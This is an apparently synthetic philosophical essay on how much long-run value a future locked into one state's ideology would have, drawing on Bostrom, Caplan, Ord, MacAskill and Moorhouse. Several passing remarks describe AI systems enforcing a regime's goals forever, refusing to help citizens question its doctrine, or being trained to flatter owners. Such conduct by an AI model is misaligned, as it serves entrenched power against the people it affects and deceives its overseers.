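# The Long-Run Moral Value of a Future Optimized Toward One State's Ideology

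## The kind of future in question and how its value is measured

Suppose one government gains control of all of human civilization, keeps it for an extremely long time, and uses the world's resources according to its official values. How good or bad would that future be over its whole length? There are four broad answers. It might be close to worthless, because it would achieve almost none of the good that was possible. It might be worse than a future in which power stays divided, but still well worth having. It might be about as good as the alternatives, if we compare it with the futures people would really have got rather than with an ideal. Or it might be worse than human extinction.

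Philosophers use "lock-in" to mean that values, institutions or the holders of power stay fixed for an extremely long time. A constitution that protected free debate forever would be a lock-in, so the term does not imply tyranny. This report concerns a narrower case, ideological lock-in, in which one regime's official values guide how civilization uses its resources. In a pluralist future, by contrast, people and groups with different values share power and can argue, bargain and change their minds.

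### What the regime would be fixing

"Official values" can mean the written doctrine, such as a constitution, party programme or scripture. It can also mean what the rulers want now, which may have little basis in the doctrine, or their idealized preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected for a long time. The value of the future depends a good deal on which of these lasts.

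A state's doctrine and its leaders' wishes have differed before. The economist Bryan Caplan, in an essay for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), notes that the founders of totalitarian movements usually believed in them, but that the leadership's attention shifted over time from remaking human nature to keeping control. China after Mao's death in 1976 shows how large the gap can become. Deng Xiaoping kept the language of socialism, adding "with Chinese characteristics", while farming passed into private hands in practice and the economy moved towards markets. Permanently fixing the doctrine of 1976 would produce a very different country from permanently fixing what China's leaders wanted ten years later.

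The rulers' idealized preferences may differ even more, and the rulers may never find out what those are. The philosophical essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a dictator could choose never to learn what is morally valuable, to avoid ending up wanting something else. A doctrine also has to be interpreted, and in Caplan's description the leader does this, so the leader's own wishes affect how it is applied. A real regime would probably lock in some mixture of doctrine and the rulers' preferences. It would still matter a great deal whether the rulers told their successors or machines to obey a text or to work out what the rulers would have wanted on reflection.

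### Counting over the whole future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what people decide today. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines a strong version, on which the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. The main reason is the future's potential size. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, which gives at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. If our descendants spread through the part of the universe they could reach, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, and it is far higher if minds can run on computers. Moral theories quite different from utilitarianism also give weight to a future that large.

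Bostrom estimates that a spreading civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. On this way of counting, whatever a regime did in its first century, including the crimes by which it took power, would make up a tiny share of the total value. Nearly all the value would depend on how the regime behaved once settled. Many readers will recoil from that, and they can keep that reaction, because how good an outcome would be is a separate question from what anyone may do to bring it about. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this reservation in *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse. He does not hold that people should maximize the good whatever the means, and he leaves room for special obligations to those alive now.

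Whole futures can be compared on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is 1. A future worse than extinction falls below 0. *Better Futures* defines the best feasible future by probability, as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It classes a future with at least 90% of that value as near-best, and one with at least half as mostly great. The answers from the beginning can be expressed as rough numbers on this scale. "Close to worthless" might mean 0.001, and "worse than pluralism but good" might mean 0.3 where a pluralist future would get 0.6. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the value of whole futures.

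Placing a future on the scale requires a moral view, so people with different moral views will place the same future at different points. People who believe in objective moral facts can read the numbers as distances from what is truly best, while others can read them, as MacAskill suggests, as distances from what they would prefer after ideal reflection. Either way, the number covers every being whose life matters, including animals and any digital minds that can be harmed, not just the citizens.

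A future can score low even if nobody in it has a bad life. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, and at peace on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. If this lasts for a billion years, it contains 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ years of happy life, which is 10⁻¹⁴, or one part in a hundred trillion, of Bostrom's 10³⁴. If value is proportional to the number of good years lived, common-sense utopia scores almost 0, but only because so many more good lives could have been lived.

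This may well make readers distrust the arithmetic. On views that put a ceiling on value, the same utopia might score close to 1, while on "fussy" views only a narrow range of futures captures most of the attainable value. Saying that a future achieves "a tiny fraction of the best" is a separate claim from saying that it is "terrible to live in", and each needs its own evidence. A future scores below 0 only if the bad things in it, such as suffering, outweigh the good.

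### An example regime

An invented case helps distinguish these claims. In the example regime, a single state governs the Earth and all human settlements beyond it. Its subjects are prosperous, live long and healthy lives, and have interesting things to do, and most of them are content. Every school teaches the one official doctrine. The state forbids open inquiry into values. Chemists may disagree about chemistry, but nobody may ask in public whether the doctrine's highest goods are the right ones, and no AI system will help a citizen who asks in private.

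The future in question is deliberately very different from Orwell's *1984*. Caplan notes in footnotes that many authoritarian governments (dictatorships that don't aim to remake their people) give their citizens reasonable prosperity and happiness, and that authoritarian rule has historically been quite durable, whereas the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. If a single regime does gain permanent control, there is no strong reason to assume in advance that it will be of the most brutal kind.

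The description doesn't specify what the doctrine holds to be good, and the score could be almost anything depending on the answer. Suppose the state spends the resources of other star systems on endless temples to its god, a possibility that *Beyond Existential Risk* raises. Its citizens might be as happy as before, but if value is proportional to the number of good lives, nearly all the potential value would be lost. If the doctrine instead favoured filling those systems with flourishing people, the same state might score rather well, even with the same censorship. If it demanded that heretics suffer without end, and the rulers carried this out, the total could fall below 0 while the loyal majority noticed nothing wrong.

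### Where the idea comes from

Worries about a permanent regime entered the modern literature as part of a wider worry about existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined such a risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but "endurable", rather than existential, because humanity could recover from it. His existential risks included a world government, perhaps inspired by religious or ecological ideas, that permanently halted technological progress. They also included a "repressive totalitarian global regime" with advanced technology, which might arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligent machine and chose its goals.

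By 2013 Bostrom had a more general name for futures of the second sort, "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches the height of its technical powers but realizes only a small part of the value it could have had, and cannot feasibly correct this. An existential catastrophe, then, is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several competing definitions, one family of which covers extinction alone. Bostrom also grants that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, since one might prevent another that would have been worse. Calling the example regime an existential catastrophe therefore does not determine its score, because the term covers extinction, at 0, as well as futures some way above 0 and others far below it.

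Caplan's 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat", examines why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended and whether they had to. Defeat in war ended Nazi rule. In the Soviet Union and China, Caplan argues, the weak point was succession, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, largely because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. He rejects economic failure as the explanation, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A regime could shut out the world to keep its future leaders from seeing how people lived elsewhere, but it would then fall behind and its neighbours would eventually overwhelm it. A totalitarian world state would have no neighbours, so Caplan concludes that it could stagnate indefinitely.

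Caplan put the chance that such a state would arise within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand or more, at 5%. His figure dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. At least 4.9 of his 5 percentage points therefore come from worlds in which the number of countries falls. Caplan admits that he is guessing, and the numbers are best read as showing where he thinks the danger lies. His essay also contains an early suggestion that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but he supports it with a long quotation from Orwell rather than an argument. He was also writing about regimes that set out to transform their subjects. He thought that most of their brutality served that aim and that only a small fraction was necessary for keeping power, so the example regime might need much less brutality.

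Later writers think advanced AI could remove the obstacles Caplan described. A state with a large enough lead in AI might overpower every rival and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to put down resistance at home. Rulers could also direct an AI system, which need not age or die, to go on enforcing their goals after their deaths, with error correction to prevent those goals from changing. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes both points but puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian order below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

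In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put such futures in their own category, "unrecoverable dystopia", alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilization. In these futures, civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Dystopia* explains that Ord sorted dystopias by how many of the people in them want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but nobody can escape it alone. The entry's example, borrowed from the writer Scott Alexander, is a society where everyone must take eight hours of electric shocks a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. In an enforced dystopia, as in *1984*, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people want the arrangement. The entry's example, from Bostrom, is a technologically brilliant society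 of machines that insist their lives are worth living, although none of them is conscious.

The example regime would probably begin as an enforced dystopia, if it is a dystopia at all, and might become a desired one within a few generations as schooling led people to want it. Its score need not change as a result. Ord's word "terrible" can mislead here, because a dystopia may be a world that few of its inhabitants would call terrible. The same entry notes that, under classical utilitarianism, a world where everyone forever enjoyed the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest nations might count as a dystopia, because so much more was possible.

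MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) shifted the emphasis from tyranny to values. He compared the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may set into something beautiful or deformed. He called this value lock-in, and it does not require a tyrant. In a passage reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argued that if the whole world came to share a single value system, there would be much less pressure on those values to change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is unusually malleable now, that anyone can shape its future values, and that history runs from early plasticity to later rigidity.

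MacAskill has since applied this thought to actual states in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He remarks that people who readily judge an AI-controlled future to be worse than a human-controlled one have no strong reason to withhold judgement on whether American or Chinese hegemony would lead to a better future. He thinks human-controlled futures probably differ dramatically in value. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the extreme case of a permanent world dictator to argue against the idea that every future must be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. The dictator's society could fall anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. Yet the same essay also lists a stable global totalitarian regime among the existential catastrophes, without further argument. Both claims can be true only if "totalitarian" already means that most of the value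 is lost, which still has to be shown for a regime like the dictator's.

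## How much is lost when the ideal is partly wrong

A regime could lose most of the future's value without being cruel, if its ideal were right about nearly everything but badly wrong about one thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a well-known version of this argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has reliably inherited human morality in detail.

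Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever, on every star it could reach. A mind that valued good feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would settle for feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend. Another might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would leave the future worthless, but not that this is true of every value.

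Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks it will come about only if somebody wants it. He argues that even a very intelligent mind might not find endless repetition dull, because human boredom, with its demand for novelty for its own sake, is an accident of our evolution. Most other minds would explore only while it helped them find something better, then stick with the best thing they had found. If nobody valued novelty, its loss would be lasting, because nobody would have a reason to bring it back.

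It isn't obvious how far this argument applies to a human regime. Its rulers get bored like anyone else and have inherited human values, unlike Yudkowsky's stock example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A written doctrine, however, omits what its writers take for granted. No party programme includes a rule against making people relive the same day forever, for example. Rulers who stayed in charge would fill most gaps of that kind without noticing, but machines carrying out the text after the rulers' deaths might not. The argument is therefore stronger against making a text permanent than against keeping a group of people in power.

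The loss also depends on how much of its resources the state devotes to its ideal. A state that devotes a tenth to its highest good and leaves the rest to its citizens' ordinary wishes will keep much of the value its doctrine leaves out, but one that devotes every star system to that good probably won't.

### Errors that nobody notices

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make a related case about human societies in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), starting with history. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and ranks fixed by birth. Prevailing moral beliefs, rather than a shortage of resources, sustained these arrangements, and often even the victims did not recognize them as wrong.

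They think the same is true today. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. People who don't care about animals can usually point to another moral catastrophe. Opponents of abortion can cite more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. On most religious views, the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers. These people can't all be right, but they agree that the world falls far short of what it could be.

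This is good evidence that large moral errors are common and hard for the people making them to see, but weaker evidence that one error can eliminate 99% of the value. A socialist can think capitalism is a disaster and still believe today's world has half the value of a socialist one. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that, on each of these views, a significant fraction of the value is missing.

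The essay lists ways in which the "common-sense utopia" described earlier could still go badly wrong despite its wealth and freedom, though many readers will feel it is close to the best we could hope for. Several of these come from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, a small population of very happy people achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, so a huge population of mildly happy people could make things worse.

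People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. They might fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or growth. If pleasure is all that matters, that future would be a triumph and a world of rich human lives would be a waste. A society could be broadly liberal and still ban the most valuable things in life because they seemed unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. The first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking hard about them, which would come close to ideological lock-in. Many of these questions have no answer that would satisfy every reasonable moral view.

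Digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, are the most important case here because they might greatly outnumber biological people. If the law treats them as software that people own, their lives might be much worse than they could have been, even if none of them suffers. But giving them full voting rights is also risky, because a fast-growing digital population could soon outvote everyone else. Anyone who thinks human values are special might regard that as the loss of almost everything of value.

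Suppose the example regime's doctrine gives no weight to the welfare of digital minds. It was written about citizens and believers, at a time when few people took the feelings of software seriously. The regime now runs its economy on digital workers, who outnumber its human subjects 99 to 1. These workers are conscious, and their lives are neutral, neither worth having nor worth avoiding, though a different design would have made them very good. Schools teach that the workers are tools, and nobody may question this in public. The human subjects are as prosperous and content as before, so they have no reason to notice anything wrong.

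### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of a future may work like a product of several factors rather than a sum. Suppose a society is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten features, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and the scores are multiplied. A society that scores 0.9 on all ten gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is below the 0.5 they require for a "mostly great" future. A society with nine perfect scores and one score of 0.01 gets 0.01, even though its average score is about 0.9.

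In the essay's own version, each factor is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages a half, so the average product of *N* factors is (1/2)ᴺ. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile reaches only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48. At the 99.99th percentile, where the essay places the best feasible future, the product is about 0.64. Dividing 0.03 by 0.64 puts the average future at roughly 0.05 on the value scale.

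Some goods seem to combine like this. The essay's example is a person who has money, friends and good physical health but is severely depressed. Without the depression their life would be excellent, but with it their life may be closer to average than to the best. Likewise, a world of happy, free people who are all copies of one another seems to lack more than a tenth of what matters.

In the example regime, 99% of the population gets nothing good out of life, so 0.01 is a natural score for the treatment of digital minds. If the other nine factors are at 0.9, the regime scores 0.9⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.004. Lowering the freedom score from 0.9 to 0.45 to account for the censorship would halve the overall score, whereas the neglect of the digital workers divides it by a hundred.

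But in this case, simply counting lives gives almost the same answer as the product, because only 1% of the possible good lives exist. The two methods could give very different answers if digital minds made up 1% of the population and humans 99%. Counting lives would then give a score of about 0.99, while the product could still be nearly 0 if the factor measures how well society treats digital minds rather than how many it mistreats. It's hard to believe that neglecting one person in a hundred cancels the good lives of the other 99. A sensible factor would have to reflect how many beings the error affects, and the score would then depend mostly on the headcount.

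### Problems with the product

A more basic limitation is that the model can't represent futures worse than extinction, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number. Allowing negative factors wouldn't help, because two of them multiply to a positive, so a society with two horrible features would be rated as good.

In the example regime, suppose that a subject's life is worth 1 and each digital worker's life is slightly bad, at −0.02, instead of neutral. The average value per life is then 0.01 − (0.99 × 0.02), or about −0.01. This small change in how the workers feel moves the regime from slightly better than extinction to slightly worse, which the product can't show.

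Asked about negative futures in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures unlikely or unimportant. Because the average of 0.03 excludes those futures, it can't be used as the expected value of a regime that might also do a great deal of harm.

The choice of factors is also arbitrary, and it greatly affects the answer. Splitting "freedom" into freedom of speech, movement and worship, and scoring each independently, reduces the average product to a quarter of what it was, although nothing about the world has changed. With 100 factors instead of five, the average drops from 0.03 to about 10⁻³⁰.

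The researcher Carl Shulman raised a related difficulty in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay. If value is that fragile, Shulman wrote, people who improve the future will still get several other factors wrong, and the result will be an extreme failure. He argued that far more is at stake in worlds where value is less fragile and things tend to go right. MacAskill replied that this argument would hold with 100 factors but perhaps not with five. He didn't give a reason to think the number is closer to five.

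Shulman's point affects how we judge a permanent regime. If almost every society would get something important wrong, a liberal future would also score close to 0, and little would be lost if the regime replaced it. If a free society would instead have reached good values, nearly everything might be lost. Shulman gave the example of preventing a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship" that disrupted a future otherwise on course to go well. MacAskill's view is roughly that if humanity survives this century, we should expect less than 10% of the best feasible value. The regime can therefore score low because value is fragile, without being much worse than the alternatives. To show that it is much worse, we would need some reason to expect moral convergence in a free society, and less of it under the regime.

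The assumption that the factors are independent fits a single regime especially badly. In the same discussion, finm noted that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any one of them. If all five factors always took the same value, the average product would be 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0.03. A regime that answers every moral question from one doctrine may well get its answers right or wrong together. Taken alone, this favours central control, but only if each answer is as good on average as it would have been elsewhere, and winning a struggle for power is not much evidence of being right about ethics.

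### Which moral views are fussy

Forethought's essay also has a more systematic argument, which doesn't rely on the product. On its scale, a future scores 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. If common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which is hard to accept. MacAskill and finm say that their own intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

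The essay calls a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, a mostly great future would be very unlikely, say below 1%, in a world where nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. On an "easygoing" view, a much wider range of futures would count as mostly great. Whether a view is fussy or easygoing depends largely on how it relates value to resources.

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources well used. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even a society that filled all of them would fall far short unless it put the resources to something close to their best use, because Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses are probably far better than all the rest. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given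 up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence comes from human brains, which are very much alike, so it is weak evidence about all the minds that could ever exist.

Bounded views put a ceiling on value, and their implications depend on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity's share is probably tiny, because the universe is enormous and may contain many other civilizations. Humanity can then affect total value only along a short stretch of the curve, which is almost straight, so in practice these views work like linear ones.

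An easygoing view requires a fairly low ceiling on the difference that humanity makes. Such a view can treat common-sense utopia as most of the way to that ceiling. But it can also, awkwardly, favour one option even when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of total value.

Such a view also needs a rule for combining good and bad. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future, *b* the amount of bad, and *f* a curve that levels off as the good increases. Counting good and bad separately gives *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*), while counting them jointly gives *f*(*g* − *b*). The choice between these rules has huge effects.

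Suppose that humanity settles all 10²² stars within reach, and that a happy civilization around one star takes us more than halfway to the ceiling on value. Suppose also that one star's worth of resources, or one part in 10²², supports misery. If we count good and bad separately and weigh them equally, this misery takes us more than halfway to the floor, so the total stays below 0.5 however much good there is elsewhere. If we count them jointly, we subtract one star's worth from 10²², which barely changes the total.

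Joint counting has its own oddity, which Forethought calls "scale tipping". If good and bad exactly cancel out across millions of galaxies, the score is 0, but adding one happy civilization around a single star raises it above 0.5. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, OscarD suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale tipping, and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest form of it. But MacAskill thought it has other problems that bounded views have, including tending to make extinction look attractive.

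The table gives rough scores for the example regime on each of these views, assuming that the regime has settled all 10²² stars, that every life uses the same amount of resources, and, generously, that the subjects' lives are the best possible use of those resources. In the last column, one millionth of all resources supports miserable digital workers, and the other workers have neutral lives.

| Moral view | All digital workers have neutral lives | One part in a million supports misery |
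|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, separate counting, with an equally distant floor | near 1 | near 0 |
| The same, with no floor | near 1 | far below 0 |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, joint counting | near 1 | near 1 |
| Average welfare times a levelling function of population | 0.01 | about 0.01 |

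If one part in a million of a future spanning 10²² stars is misery, that amounts to 10¹⁶ star systems' worth. Under joint counting, the regime still scores close to the maximum.

Measuring a regime by joint counting alone overlooks suffering on a scale that most people would find appalling. In the last row, which has a ceiling and avoids scale tipping, the regime still scores only 0.01 because the neutral lives lower the average.

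Moorhouse and MacAskill find something unattractive in each easygoing view and conclude that most plausible views are fussy. But linear views also have unattractive consequences. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds that harder to believe than scale tipping has some reason to stay easygoing. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that easygoing positions are less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed". People who think that some futures can't be compared won't be able to give the regime a single score.

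Someone unsure which view is right might average the scores. Giving equal weight to the linear view and to joint counting puts the regime at about 0.5 if all its workers' lives are neutral. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on both views, and Forethought's essay argues that it doesn't. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If we always fixed the gap at 1, that discovery would have cut the weight of linear views in ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that linear views should count for more when all the options are better than extinction. That would lower the regime's score towards 0.01.

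Even a future that scores 0.01 would contain much that is good. Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of a "missing mood" in this way of scoring, because a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value can sound hollow even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and might far exceed all the good in history so far. The example regime has 10²⁰ star systems' worth of good lives. With a billion people per system, that is 10²⁹ people living well at once. The score is low because of what the other 99% of the population could have had.

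### Official doctrines and liberal habits

Liberal societies have made similar omissions. Democracies built factory farms, and their laws currently treat AI systems as property. A liberal society could easily make the example regime's mistake about digital minds, particularly if the owners of those minds profited from the mistake and trained AI advisers to tell them what they wanted to hear.

A state guided by an official ideology might even do better on some questions than a society that follows its citizens' ordinary wishes. Few people today feel that adding more happy people would improve the world, so such a society may never settle distant galaxies to make room for them. If adding happy people does improve the world, as the total view holds, that would be an enormous loss, and a doctrine that demanded settlement could avoid it. If only a narrow range of futures is very good, somebody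 probably has to pursue one deliberately to reach it, and an ideology at least gives a state a goal to pursue.

The regime has to choose its aim early. MacAskill argues that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. A doctrine written before digital minds existed could cover them only by luck or through very general wording. "Relieve suffering wherever it occurs" would include beings no one had imagined when it was written, while a doctrine about the greatness of one nation would leave out nearly everyone. Rulers can read almost anything into broad wording, which makes it dangerous, but it also makes this kind of omission less likely.

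Enforcement matters at least as much. In a liberal society, somebody who thinks the digital workers have feelings can publish the evidence, and people who care about the workers can try to bargain for better treatment through moral trade. Free speech doesn't guarantee that the error will be corrected, since critics of slavery and factory farming often lost for a long time. But the example regime makes correction much harder by forbidding people to ask whether the workers have feelings. Its doctrine could include an order to keep looking for beings whose welfare it had overlooked, but obeying that order would require the open inquiry into values that the regime bans.

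## Whether a ruling power would come to better values

The example regime bans its subjects from open inquiry. Its rulers could still question the doctrine among themselves, and they would have far better help than any philosopher has had.

Suppose the state has a single ruler who expects to live for millions of years and has an AI adviser that reasons about ethics better than any human. She asks it to look for mistakes in the doctrine, and it tells her that the digital workers are conscious and could have wonderful lives if the state redesigned them. With no rivals to hurry her, she spends a few centuries checking the argument, accepts it and orders the redesign. There has been no election or public debate, but on a linear view the regime's score rises from about 0.01 to near 1.

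MacAskill and Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. These readers thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable, come to want it, and largely bring it about.

The fragility of value doesn't refute this, because a narrow target is mainly a problem for people who aren't aiming at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

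There are good reasons to think an adviser of this kind would help. Bostrom has suggested that philosophy progresses slowly because human brains are badly suited to it, and he compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Many moral disagreements may also come from factual mistakes, or from reasoning errors that people would admit once someone pointed them out, and an AI could clear up both. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years and beginning from a different starting point.

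A dictatorship has one advantage over a free society, which is that only one person has to change her mind for digital workers to be treated better. In a free society, citizens who live off those workers' labour might vote against better treatment for ever.

A good outcome can matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. To use invented numbers, if one ruler in ten reflected well and reached a score of 0.9, while the other nine stayed at 0.01, the average would be about 0.1, and roughly nine-tenths of it would come from the one who reflected. On a linear view, how bad a permanent dictatorship would be therefore depends on how often a dictator would reflect well.

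### Wanting whatever turns out to be good

The ruler has to want to do good, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone who wants the good *de re* wants particular things, such as helping the poor or supporting a friend, and happens to believe they are good. She wouldn't change course if she learned something else was better.

A ruler brought up on an official doctrine probably wants the particular things it praises. If she builds temples because she loves her god, proof that they do nobody any good gives her a reason to stop only if she also cares about doing good as such. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people care much about this. People today seldom act as if they were deeply ignorant about ethics and eager to learn more. They like various things, including their own power, and want more of them.

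This isn't always a fault. In one of their examples, you are about to buy your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer see a reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, and would spend the money differently. Most people would still buy the present. A ruler may feel the same way about her nation or faith.

She also has to leave the inquiry free to consider any question and reach any conclusion. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme rather than whether it is a mistake. A ruler could likewise tell her AI to examine everything except the supremacy of the nation. Its reflection might then be long and brilliant but never address the doctrine's worst error.

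The harm done by forbidding an AI adviser to question the state's doctrine depends on the kind of error the rulers are making. If the doctrine says that all suffering matters, and the rulers merely believe that software can't feel anything, the adviser can correct them without questioning the doctrine. But if the doctrine says that only citizens matter, evidence that software workers have feelings won't help. Superintelligent advice is likely to be much better at correcting factual mistakes than at changing what somebody ultimately cares about.

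Finally, the ruler has to act on the result. An argument that would convince her after a million years of thought, with a much better brain, may not convince her now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. She could defer to her wiser self without following the argument, but they suspect that many people would find their idealized selves alien and unattractive. Her caution would be understandable, because until she has gone through the process herself, she may be unable to tell whether her wiser self has discovered something wonderful or had its mind damaged along the way.

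Merely considering some ideas may make a person likely to adopt them and unlikely ever to give them up. If many people think independently, a few might fall for such an idea while others notice what has happened, but a ruler who reflects alone has no one else to notice.

### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, people can discover moral truths through reflection, so their moral beliefs are more likely to converge. But the truth might be very strange and far from anything the ruler wants.

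How a ruler would respond to learning the moral truth depends on how moral beliefs are connected to motives. According to internalists, sincerely believing that an act is wrong makes a person at least somewhat reluctant to do it. The ruler then has a reason to avoid learning the truth, just as some people would rather not hear how much they ought to give to charity. According to externalists, she could accept the truth and feel no urge to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer charity as a possible example of this, since some people come to believe they have a duty to give but still don't.

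A wilfully ignorant ruler could still come to better values. She can only avoid a conclusion if she suspects roughly what it will be, and over a million years, if she is curious, she might stumble on it anyway. This would be much less likely if she had already told her machines to enforce the doctrine for ever.

For the case where there are no such facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism, which makes what is good for a person to bring about depend on that person's own attitudes or, in more sophisticated forms, on their idealized preferences. A ruler who reflects and then acts on the result will produce a future that is good by her own standards, and she will have little trouble wanting it. The difficulty is that it may not be good by anyone else's standards. One of her subjects, judging the same future by his own idealized preferences, might score it at 0.001 when she scored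 it near 1.

Even two decent people may not agree closely enough to avoid this. If both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best out of a vast range that nobody has ever had. If nothing outside their own attitudes settles these questions, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect the same answers. They compare agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People who aren't utilitarians must also decide such things as whether beauty or untouched nature has value when it benefits nobody, and how much happiness is worth giving up for knowledge.

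The method of reflection involves choices as well. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition, and at what point an argument crosses from persuasion into manipulation. Even the order in which the ruler reads books or has new experiences could affect which values she ends up with.

She might try to settle this by adopting whichever method her idealized self would choose, but that is circular. Many methods, including thorough brainwashing, would turn her into someone who approved of the method. If she instead uses the method she likes best today, her current preferences, with all their faults, determine which of her preferences survive.

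Reflection could still rule some things out. Perhaps almost every plausible method of reflection would lead her to reject pointless torture, even if different methods led to quite different ideals. Avoiding the worst mistakes might be enough for a mostly great future on an easygoing moral view, but not on a fussy one, because nearly all of the huge number of remaining futures would score close to 0.

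### Too rich to be selfish

Another argument for optimism is that a world ruler would benefit less and less from spending on herself. A second palace adds less to her life than the first, and the thousandth adds almost nothing. But the thousandth person she helps matters as much as the first, so even a ruler with only a weak wish to do good should end up spending nearly everything on it once she is rich enough.

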